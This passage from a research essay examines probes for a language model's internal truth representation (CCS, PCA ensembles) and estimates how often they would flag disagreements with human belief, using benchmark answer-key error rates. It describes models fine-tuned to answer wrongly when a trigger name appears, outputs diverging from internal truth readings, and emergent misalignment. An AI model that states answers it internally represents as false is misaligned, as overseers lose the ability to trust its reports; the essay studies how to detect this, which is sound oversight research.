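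A commenter on Burns's proposal thought that even a few thousand candidates was optimistic and that 2 to the power of several hundred was more likely. Suppose a model stored each fact on its own axis, with +1 for the true version and −1 for its negation. A probe summing all the axes would classify every statement correctly. Reversing the sign on one axis would produce a probe that got that fact backwards but was still perfectly consistent and confident. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs, each giving a different probe, and any of them would satisfy CCS.

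The commenter didn't expect real models to store facts this way one by one, but thought they might store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. If truth became useful late in training, the model could combine the existing groups instead of building a separate representation of truth.

*How labels reduce the list.* If the groups were as separate as this, one correct label would fix the sign for each group, so 300 labels would reduce the 2³⁰⁰ candidates to one. If nobody could label forty of the groups, about a trillion candidates would remain. They would disagree on every question in those forty groups and agree on all the others. Abstaining on any disagreement would then mean answering only on topics where people already had labels.

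The same commenter proposed a way to avoid listing the candidates. For each new input, the method would search for a predictor that is consistent overall but classifies this input differently from obviously good ones, and would flag the input as suspect if it found one. This checks for disagreement among all possible candidates at once. In the forty unlabelled groups the search would always succeed, so the method also needs a preference for simple or prominent predictors to exclude the arbitrary ones. The flag rate then depends on how strong that preference is.

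Another commenter replied that a model cannot have exponentially many features, because the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters. The commenter estimated this limit at about *w*² log *w*, where *w* is the number of activations in a layer. The person who had raised the original objection answered that "feature" here meant only a direction with a low CCS penalty, and that the example has exponentially many of those. They said a stricter definition might reduce the number, but they did not know what the definition should be.

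Later theory weakens the objection that a layer has no room for so many features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that about *k*² log *m* neurons are enough to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at once, even if a simple weighted sum must be able to read each one. For a fixed *k*, doubling the neurons squares the number of features. The construction gives each feature a random direction, and random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many neurons. Each active feature therefore interferes only slightly with the reading of any other, and the total interference from *k* of them stays within the permitted error.

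The theorem is about what a layer can store, and a model would still need parameters to compute each feature from text. It also assumes that few features are active at once, whereas a truth-like feature is active on nearly every statement. So the result does not show that a model has exponentially many separately computed notions of truth. But the sign-flipped probes don't need separate computation, since anyone who can read the underlying groups can combine them in any way. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether to count the groups or their combinations.

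*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a possible stricter definition. It treats a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a dictionary of features, and compares dictionaries by their size and by how many entries they need to describe an input. If the inputs cover every combination of features, any other dictionary that is efficient by both measures must sometimes use at least twice as many entries. That would give a reason to count the groups and exclude arbitrary combinations. But truth might be a combination of features, and then this definition would exclude the feature the developer wants.

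In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger ran CCS repeatedly on the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. Roger added that combinations of these directions often worked too, so picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million combinations.

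One of the CCS paper's authors replied that the twenty probes might sort statements into true and false in almost the same way. Many different boundaries can separate two well-spaced clusters in a high-dimensional space. A commenter gave a simple example in which every coordinate contains the same quantity plus its own small error, much as twenty thermometers in one room all measure the same temperature.

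Roger also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced probe accuracy to about 50%. Another commenter constructed data with two independent clues to the answer and found that the same operation destroyed both, so the CCS author's reading of Roger's result as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature seems too strong.

How often the twenty probes would disagree depends on both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap. If each probe were wrong on 9% of questions and their errors were independent, at least one would disagree with the others on about 85% of questions. If their errors were identical, they would never disagree. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how often the probes give different answers.

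Stricter consistency tests might shorten the list by excluding many of the sign-flipped probes. One commenter suggested checking that a candidate that classifies both *P* and "*P* implies *Q*" as true also classifies *Q* as true. A probe that reversed only the facts about climate would probably fail, since those facts are connected to facts about physics and weather that it doesn't reverse. A coherent human-belief feature or a good simulation of another AI system could still pass.

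Simulation is a separate reason to expect a long list. A very capable model might represent the beliefs of many other agents, some as well informed as the model, and some of these representations might appear only with particular prompts. Given Burns's point about Bill Gates, a short list is still plausible for prompts that mention nobody in particular, but less plausible for a prompt about a debate between experts.

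Some evidence suggests that models represent truth in more than one dimension. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for "true" and "false" across 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small models, a single axis captured less of what a full probe could read when the model didn't know a larger share of the facts. A truth feature might therefore be fairly simple on familiar material and more complicated on frontier questions, where a developer has the fewest labels for choosing between candidate features.

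Burns's short list seems more plausible if it counts candidates that behave differently on ordinary questions than if it counts directions. The exponential argument seems strongest for topics with little connection to anything people can check. If both are right, extra candidates would add few flags on ordinary questions but a great many on some frontier questions.

### Mixed traffic

A deployed system receives many types of question, and each type has its own flag rate. If type *t* makes up a share *sₜ* of the questions and has a flag rate *fₜ*, the overall rate is

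*F* = Σ *sₜfₜ*

The earlier example with 10,500 questions is an instance of this. The original questions make up 95.2% of the total and have a flag rate of 9.5%. The other 4.8% have a flag rate of 100%, so the overall flag rate is 13.8%.

Read-out error changes where the flags come from. Suppose that 95% of questions are ordinary and the features truly differ on 2% of them, while the other 5% are hard and the features truly differ on 30% of them. With perfect probes, the overall flag rate would be 3.4%. If each probe were independently wrong on 5% of questions, flags would fire on 11.1% of ordinary questions and 33.8% of hard ones, or about 12.3% overall. Only a quarter of those flags would reflect a true difference between the features. Hard questions would produce 14% of all flags but 44% of the flags that reflect a true difference.

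The real shares and human error rates have to come from records of what people ask and how often they are wrong. If one question in a thousand were a frontier question, flagging all of them would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the overall flag rate. Changes in read-out error on ordinary questions could easily hide an effect that small, so a developer interested in frontier questions has to measure their flag rate separately.

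## Experiments on how often truth readings disagree inside language models

Researchers do not yet seem to have read a model-belief feature and a human-belief feature on the same large set of questions and counted the disagreements. They have compared other readings, such as a probe with the model's own answer, or two probes with each other. These comparisons give some idea of how often disagreements would be flagged and why, although errors in the readings can easily produce more flags than real differences do.

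Many of the experiments report an AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff between true and false, so a probe with a high AUC can still be wrong half the time if its cutoff is badly placed.

### Probes and the model's own answers

The model's own answer is the easiest reading to compare with a probe. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and short factual claims (CREAK). For each question, they recorded how much probability the model gave the correct answer and how much a probe trained on labelled examples gave it.

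They then sorted the results into nine categories by whether each probability was low, middling or high. In most disagreements, one of the two probabilities was middling, which makes them closer to confidence-gap flags than to contradiction flags. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of cases where a confident probe was right and a confident answer was wrong, but the probe also made many confident errors on that dataset.

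Liu and colleagues chart the share of each category, but their accuracy figures also limit the total. For GPT-J, the contradiction-rate formula gives the following ranges, depending on how many errors the two readings shared.

| Dataset | Model's answers correct | Probe correct | Fewest possible disagreements | If errors were independent | Most possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.7% | 47% | 75.7% |
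| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 4.5% | 24% | 27.3% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 20.6% | 50% | 78.6% |

The ranges are wide because the readings were inaccurate. On BoolQ the two readings were almost equally accurate, so the flag rate could be almost anything up to three-quarters.

A weighted average of the two probabilities was right on 90.5% of the SciQ questions, better than either reading alone, so in some disagreements the model's answers must have contained information that the probe missed. But a developer would need labelled questions to set the weights. Labels also explain part of the probe's advantage, because the probe was trained on thousands of them and the model on none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ.

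GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, and the researchers suspected that a better prompt would have changed the result considerably. A later experiment shows how a model can score 50% on questions it is able to answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. Each problem listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

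A probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of them correctly, even though it was trained only on problems with a different logical structure. Most of this information was also present in the model's output, so it was not hidden inside the model. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each possible word a score called a logit, and the difference between the logits for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The difference was larger for valid conclusions but positive for every conclusion, valid or invalid, so the model always answered YES. Replacing the cut-off of zero with a single value fitted on other problems raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%.

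Comparing the probe with the model's literal answers would therefore have flagged between 40% and 60% of these problems, or between 9% and 29% with the corrected cut-off. Changing the prompt alone can have the same effect as correcting the cut-off. Putting four worked examples before each problem moved the model's scores back to the middle and gave an accuracy of 81.4%.

The larger Qwen3-4B did not have this problem, and its results give a flag rate, which is rare in this literature. The percentages that Villuri and colleagues report imply these counts.

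| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| Model wrong | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The probe and the model disagreed on 82 problems, or 6.8%. The model also got 82 problems wrong. Abstaining whenever the two disagreed would have avoided 52 of these errors and withheld 30 correct answers. The other 30 errors would have gone unflagged because the probe made them too. If the errors had been independent, the probe and the model would have disagreed on about 11% of the problems and shared only about 4 errors. Shared errors are therefore common in practice, at least when both readings come from the same model.

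Disagreements can also come from the answer format. Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, and a comparison that didn't account for this would have flagged all of them. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reply with arbitrary letters, "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, its AUC was 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The model's scores were almost perfectly backwards, so a probe that read the answer correctly would have disagreed with nearly all of them.

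In this experiment, the probe's advantage in AUC over the logits shrank as the models grew, from 0.076 at the smallest size to 0.008 at the largest. If this continues, comparing a probe with the model's answer will produce few flags in large models, at least on problems with a clear format. However, the probe must have been predicting validity partly from how plausible the conclusion sounded, which is also how people make many of their mistakes. On the smallest model, a probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it was also given the premises.

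### Consistency across a model's answers

Capable models also give more consistent answers to differently worded questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models about kidney disease in real patients, hidden roles in a party game, and the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, and the models received 16 different requests about each one. Some requests asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. The researchers then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers to requests they had held back.

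For the most capable models, the prediction ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. Allowing two numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

This result suggests that contradictions among a strong model's own answers are becoming a less common source of flags. It doesn't count against a separate human-belief feature, because every request concerned the same unknown fact and none asked what people would say about it. A model could represent human opinion in detail without this affecting any of the 16 answers.

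Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief changed meaningfully while a model reasoned about a case. Two accurate readings could therefore disagree if they were taken at different points in the reasoning, so a developer would need to take both at the same point.

### Probes that follow an opinion

A probe can also disagree with the truth because it has learned to detect something else. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the penalty in contrast-consistent search (CCS). They also proved that, given any probe, one can construct another that has exactly the same penalty and gives any chosen answers. Two probes with the same penalty could therefore disagree on any share of the questions, from none to all. The second theorem does not guarantee that training would find the constructed probe, or that a probe as simple as those used in practice could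 give those answers.

Their experiments tested which probes training finds. In one, they showed the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each with an added sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods, including CCS, produced probes that accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Because her opinion was random, a probe that predicted it would have disagreed half the time with one that predicted whether the review was positive.

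Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result than a human-belief feature. Each text ended with "positive" or "negative", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether that word matched the one attributed to Alice.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the situation a developer would face. The model had to choose the topic of each of several short texts. The prompt included examples in which a character named Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. She always answered those wrong because she disliked capitalism. The final text came without Alice's opinion. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. On texts about companies, almost half predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the rest gave the right one. The probes did relatively well on all other topics.

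Here, two candidates could agree on the topics used to check them and disagree on another topic. Companies made up half the texts, so the two kinds of probe would have disagreed on roughly half of them. But a developer who trained only two probes would have had about an even chance of getting two of the same kind, and then there would have been almost no flags. With ten probes, the chance that all ten followed the same rule would have been about 0.2%. Repeating the training takes little compute and can show whether a method has settled on one feature, but it would not reveal a feature that every run missed.

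Using a different method may help less than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most and does not use the consistency that CCS rewards. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would have, so they must have shared more errors than expected by chance.

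Later work found the same problem in more realistic data and across more methods. Canavan and colleagues used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and asked each method to pick the right one. They altered one solution in each pair at random. When the alteration added a character to the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. None of these alterations was relevant to the maths, so the size of the effect probably depends on how prominently the model represents each one. Agreement had the largest effect, which suggests that these methods may struggle to tell truth from human opinion.

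Canavan and colleagues saw most methods follow political leaning on political claims from LIAR, a collection of statements that a fact-checking website had rated. All but one type of method did this even when the prompt asked whether the claims were factually correct. Leaning and truth were uncorrelated in this collection, so a truth probe would have disagreed with any of those methods on a large share of the claims for reasons unrelated to what people know.

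The exception was an ensemble of PCA probes, which is a weighted combination of many directions. One version combined as many as 256 probes, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the existing combination on most examples. This gives a single answer to every question, but it removes the disagreements a developer would want to see, and a group of probes that mostly track politics will still produce a political answer.

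The PCA ensembles' success also did not carry over to another task, labeling whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Nearly every method's labels matched whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as they matched whether it was sexually explicit. The exception this time was a prompting method that repeatedly used the model's own labels as examples for the next round. No method got both tasks right, and a developer without correct labels could not have known which method to trust on either task.

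When the training data was so unbalanced that 99% or more of the computer commands were safe, no method trained on them had an AUC above 0.75 at separating safe commands from malicious ones. A probe trained instead on easy, labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Real differences between human and model belief may be rare in ordinary use, so methods that do poorly on rare cases could easily miss them.

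### Probes from different layers and tasks

Two truth probes can also disagree because they come from different layers. Poulis and colleagues found that in early layers, whether a sentence is affirmative or negated explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general truth direction explained about 10%. For simple factual statements, probes from later layers pointed in increasingly similar directions, so two late-layer probes should mostly agree. They converged less for arithmetic and for statements that took several steps to check, so flags caused by the choice of layer would be more common on hard questions.

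Disagreement also depends on the type of question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions separating right from wrong answers in different tasks were nearly perpendicular. This would explain why probes often work on tasks similar to the ones they were trained on and fail on very different ones. A developer who compared a probe trained on facts with one trained on arithmetic could see frequent flags even if the model's beliefs were consistent.

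Both results make a high flag rate on frontier questions hard to interpret. Those questions tend to require many steps and to differ from any labeled examples, and truth probes start to disagree with each other under these conditions. Before attributing such flags to a difference between human belief and model belief, a developer should check how often several probes for the same feature disagree on the same questions.

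### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by building the disagreement into the models. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, making 96 models. Each answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high if the prompt named Bob.

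"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tested probes on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The probes were trained only on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. Those from the middle layers mostly still indicated the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% matched a probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes and 100% matched a probe given correct labels on Alice's questions. When trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it scored 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87.

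A model can output one answer while a truth feature indicates another, and a probe can read that feature even if its training data contains no examples of the disagreement. Probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. A middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe would then disagree on Bob's questions and agree on Alice's, which is the pattern a useful flag requires.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that works much like a flag. It learned which combinations of probe readings, taken from every layer, were normal on Alice's easy questions, and then looked for unusual combinations. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, but this does not directly measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

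Even a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can produce many false flags. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width for Alice and for Bob. A threshold that flags 5% of Alice's questions would flag about 75% of Bob's. If one question in a hundred were Bob's, the detector would flag 5.7% of all questions, and only about 13% of the flagged questions would be Bob's.

Truth and error were also unusually distinct in these models. A single name triggered the errors, which usually followed a simple rule. Models learn human mistakes from a vast amount of ordinary text, where the mistakes are mixed with correct information and no name marks them.

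*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used mistakes that people actually made. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters from the past. They used truth probes on the model to score false statements that each character would have believed, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible ether carries light. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

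After fine-tuning on answers written in character, the model almost always adopted the character's identity, but the probe's average score for the old falsehoods rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. The outputs had changed far more than the truth reading, which suggests that comparing the two would produce many flags.

The score of 0.43 is still surprisingly high for false statements. Training added only 0.05, so these must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. The truth reading may lean towards what people once believed, or these claims may be less obviously false than the ones used to set the scale. If human belief pulls the truth reading towards the middle, fewer disagreements with human opinion will appear as confident contradictions.

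Other kinds of training moved the truth reading more. A method that trains a character's values and outlook raised the scores of the old falsehoods by 0.124. The largest change was a rise of 0.28 in the scores of false statements about historical atrocities. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. If training shifts a probe's truth reading along with the model's output, a flag that compares the two becomes less likely to fire.

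### Whether models represent human mistakes

None of this shows whether a model represents human mistakes accurately enough to have a useful human-belief feature. Such a feature would need to indicate which questions informed people get wrong, not just that they are wrong about 10% of the time.

In July 2026 an independent researcher ran a one-day test of a related ability, whether newer models could imitate the errors of older ones. GPT-4o had answered 105 multiple-choice maths problems wrongly. Answering normally, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong answer on 24 of them. When the prompt asked it to first consider what mistakes GPT-4o was likely to make, it matched GPT-4o's answer on 52. It could do this without writing out any reasoning.

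A further check suggests that this result came from imitating a generally weaker model, whichever model was named, rather than from knowledge of GPT-4o's mistakes. The researcher kept the question and the prompt the same and changed only the name of the model to imitate. On 211 questions where the two named models had given different answers, GPT-5.4 gave the same imitation under both names 197 times. A Claude Opus model did so on 202 of 209 questions.

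The test also counted matches only on questions that GPT-4o, the older model, had got wrong. An imitation that makes more mistakes overall will match more of GPT-4o's mistakes by chance, so its errors on questions that GPT-4o answered correctly matter just as much.

A human-belief feature with the same weakness could produce a believable flag rate while flagging the wrong questions. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, humans were wrong on 1,000, and a perfect comparison with the model raised 950 flags. Suppose the feature reproduced only half of the human errors and wrongly indicated 500 others, independently of the model's own mistakes. The comparison would then raise about 1,130 flags, a rate of 11.3% instead of the correct 9.5%. Fewer than half of those flags would mark a real difference between the model and informed humans, and about 410 real differences would go unflagged.

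Models may well do better with people than with other models, because they have read far more text by people than answers by GPT-4o, and many people make the same mistakes. Informed human belief is also a kind of group opinion, so a model doesn't have to tell individuals apart. The weakness seems most likely to matter on specialised questions, where only a few people have written anything and their mistakes may be hard to predict.

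*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to imitate students who held a misconception, then gave them different kinds of feedback. A realistic student would change the answer when the feedback addressed that misconception, and would otherwise tend to keep it. The models dropped the misconception and worked out the right answer at any sign of correction. A reading of human belief taken from such an imitation could therefore change with small details of the conversation, which would raise or remove flags.

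Training can improve this kind of imitation. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated artificial examples of faulty reasoning and checked that each wrong answer fitted the misconception behind it. Models trained on these examples more accurately simulated the wrong answers of students with particular misconceptions. A developer might therefore be able to train a good predictor of human error even if the original model did not have one. The predictor could directly supply the human side of a disagreement flag, but its accuracy on frontier questions would depend on whether experts make the same kinds of mistakes there as on questions with known answers.

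Prompted imitation is also indirect evidence about internal features. A model might represent a common mistake clearly and still give the right answer when asked to imitate it. When prompted to predict the older model's errors on the maths problems, Claude Opus mostly predicted that the older model would succeed, and gave the correct answer. A probe trained on what people say, including their mistakes, would be a more direct test than prompted imitation.

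### Questions with known answers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers or had labels that served as answers. They needed these to tell whether a probe was following the truth, an opinion or something irrelevant. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not practically test their methods where human experts struggle, because they would have nothing to score the results against. Their hard questions were the hardest quarter of the questions in datasets that already had answers.

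The researchers also chose how often the readings would differ. Half of the logic problems had invalid conclusions, half of the topic questions were about companies, and Alice's opinion of each film review was random. These choices make disagreement easy to study, but its frequency in these experiments is almost no evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

A developer could count the flags on a list of open problems without knowing any of the answers. It would be harder to tell how many of those flags came from a real difference between what the model believes and what humans believe, because a method can fail on such problems without anyone noticing. None of these experiments measures that share on open problems, or provides a read-out error rate that a developer could safely assume for them.

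## Records of human error and of what people ask AI systems

To estimate a flag rate for real use, a developer needs to know how often informed human belief is wrong and what share of users' questions it doesn't cover. Nobody has measured either number directly. The closest records of human error are cases where experts gave an answer and someone later checked it. AI benchmarks contain thousands of these cases.

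### Answer keys that experts wrote

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them thoroughly. The final count was 147 out of 350 problems, or 42%, of which the update of 12 June corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

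The review covered the whole benchmark, so the 42% figure doesn't depend on a sample. It also seems to depend little on difficulty within the benchmark, since the rate was about 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest. But 42% probably overstates the rate of false belief, because a slip in the wording can make a problem unanswerable even if its author understood the mathematics. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that models' scores rose across the board on the corrected version, so many of the models' apparent mistakes had been mistakes in the benchmark.

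Another group of mathematicians had a much lower error rate. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. After an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, the team revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and dropped three. During later test runs they corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. So about 4% of the answers were still wrong after the review.

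These authors had already caught other mistakes by then. They submitted the answer first and a worked solution later, and several found an error while writing the solution. Others changed their answers after seeing the models' replies. The same experts would have had a higher error rate a few weeks earlier, and many of the FrontierMath errors would presumably have disappeared if the authors had spent another day on each problem. What informed people believe depends on how much time they have, so an error rate is meaningful only for a stated amount of checking.

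Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and several groups have checked it. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to look for peer-reviewed papers that directly contradicted the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. The literature contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

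The exam's organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and added the result to their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, but it would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented. The counting rule therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between their rate and FutureHouse's.

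*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were repaired or left uncertain cannot all be counted as wrong answers, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, and many of the uncertain questions were in fields such as the humanities and engineering, where the team could not settle the answer.

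Of the questions that failed the first check, 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine had wrong answers. If we assume the same share of questions failed in every subject, about 27% of all the mathematics answers and 28% of those in biology and medicine were wrong, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. But some of these "errors" were differences of interpretation. One question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second would accept a word if both were the same model. The official answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably have defended the original.

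### Selection by disagreement

Humanity's Last Exam was almost bound to collect wrong answers because of how its questions were chosen. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question went forward only if leading language models failed to give the contributor's answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to expert reviewers.

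A question can pass because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong. Suppose only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and the models failed to match any of these. All 3,500 would pass, making up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The true numbers are unknown, since people could try several versions of the same question and reviewers would have removed some of the bad ones. But the example shows that experts could be wrong only about one time in twenty and the error rate after filtering could still be near 30%.

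The filter worked much like a disagreement flag, since it kept the questions on which the contributor's answer and the models' answers differed. The audits of this exam therefore come closer to estimating how often humans are wrong when a model disagrees with them than how often humans are wrong overall. The filtering models were also much weaker than current ones, so most of the disagreements were probably the models' mistakes. A stronger model would disagree with experts less often, and humans would be wrong in a larger share of those disagreements. The Leipzig organisers used a milder filter, which kept a question if up to three of five models got it right. This may partly explain why they found fewer wrong answers.

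MMLU, an older benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, did not select questions because models failed them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, published in 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contained an error. Errors included unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no right answer, several right answers, or the wrong answer marked. In virology, 57% of the rechecked questions had an error. Such an uneven error rate is more likely to reflect careless compilation of particular subjects than false beliefs among virologists.

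6.49% therefore looks like a generous upper estimate of how often informed people are wrong on questions that people regard as settled. MMLU is also harder than most everyday questions. The rate for hard questions is much less certain. The four wrong answers in Leipzig, the organisers' 18% for Humanity's Last Exam and Epoch's 42% come from experts of broadly similar standing, and differences in selection and checking probably explain much of the spread.

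### Medical practice and published research

Medicine has records of a different kind of mistake, in which a whole profession acted on a belief for years. *A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than an earlier or simpler alternative, or was worse. Another 138 articles confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. One of the reversed practices was the widespread use of stents, small tubes that hold narrowed arteries open, for stable heart disease. A large trial found that adding stents to drug treatment prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than drug treatment alone.

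The 363 articles cover practices that people doubted, so they don't show that 40% of all medical practice is mistaken. Researchers seldom run an expensive trial of something that nobody doubts, and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results. Humanity's Last Exam is selective in a similar way, because it consists of questions that models got wrong.

Large replication projects, which repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold, chose their material more systematically. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported a statistically significant effect, 35 did so again. If every original effect had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have done so.

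A claim may still be true after a replication fails. The effect may be smaller than first reported and too small for the new study to detect, or it may depend on some detail of the original setting. Published findings are also an imperfect measure of informed human belief, because experienced researchers discount surprising results. In a later project, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. Before the results were known, other researchers bet on which ones would succeed, and the betting prices implied an average chance of about 63%, almost exactly the share that did. Because these researchers were not confidently wrong about the failures, a feature that represented their beliefs accurately would have shown considerable doubt, and a better-informed model would often have raised a confidence-gap flag instead of a contradiction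 flag.

Medical reversals also show why a high human error rate need not produce many flags. When the necessary evidence does not yet exist, neither humans nor a model can do much better than make a good guess. Before the stent trial, a language model trained on the same papers the doctors had read would probably have made the same mistake, and a shared mistake does not raise a contradiction flag.

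Mathematics is different because all the information is already there. Someone with the same information could find the mistakes in FrontierMath and the Leipzig questions by thinking harder, and AI systems did find many of them. For estimating flags, the error rate of a mathematics answer key is probably more useful than one from medicine, even though the medical errors did far more harm.

### What people ask

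The largest public study of what people ask an AI assistant is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published with OpenAI in 2025. They used an automated classifier to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose, so no person had to read them. The sample included consumer accounts but not business customers. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages.

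The researchers also divided messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the system to produce something, such as an email or code, and 11% did neither, for instance because the user was chatting or playing a game. Some messages in the first group, such as "What temperature should chicken reach?", have a true-or-false answer, but others, such as "How should I ask for a raise?", don't. Requests for a draft have no single answer either, although the draft may contain factual claims that a probe could examine.

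The share of all messages flagged depends on how many have a true-or-false answer. If half did, and 2.6% of those were flagged, 1.3% of all messages would be flagged. In practice, some of the other half might be flagged too, because Canavan and colleagues found that many unsupervised methods gave confident readings on political value judgements. A developer would therefore need some way to recognise questions without a true answer and exclude them from the comparison.

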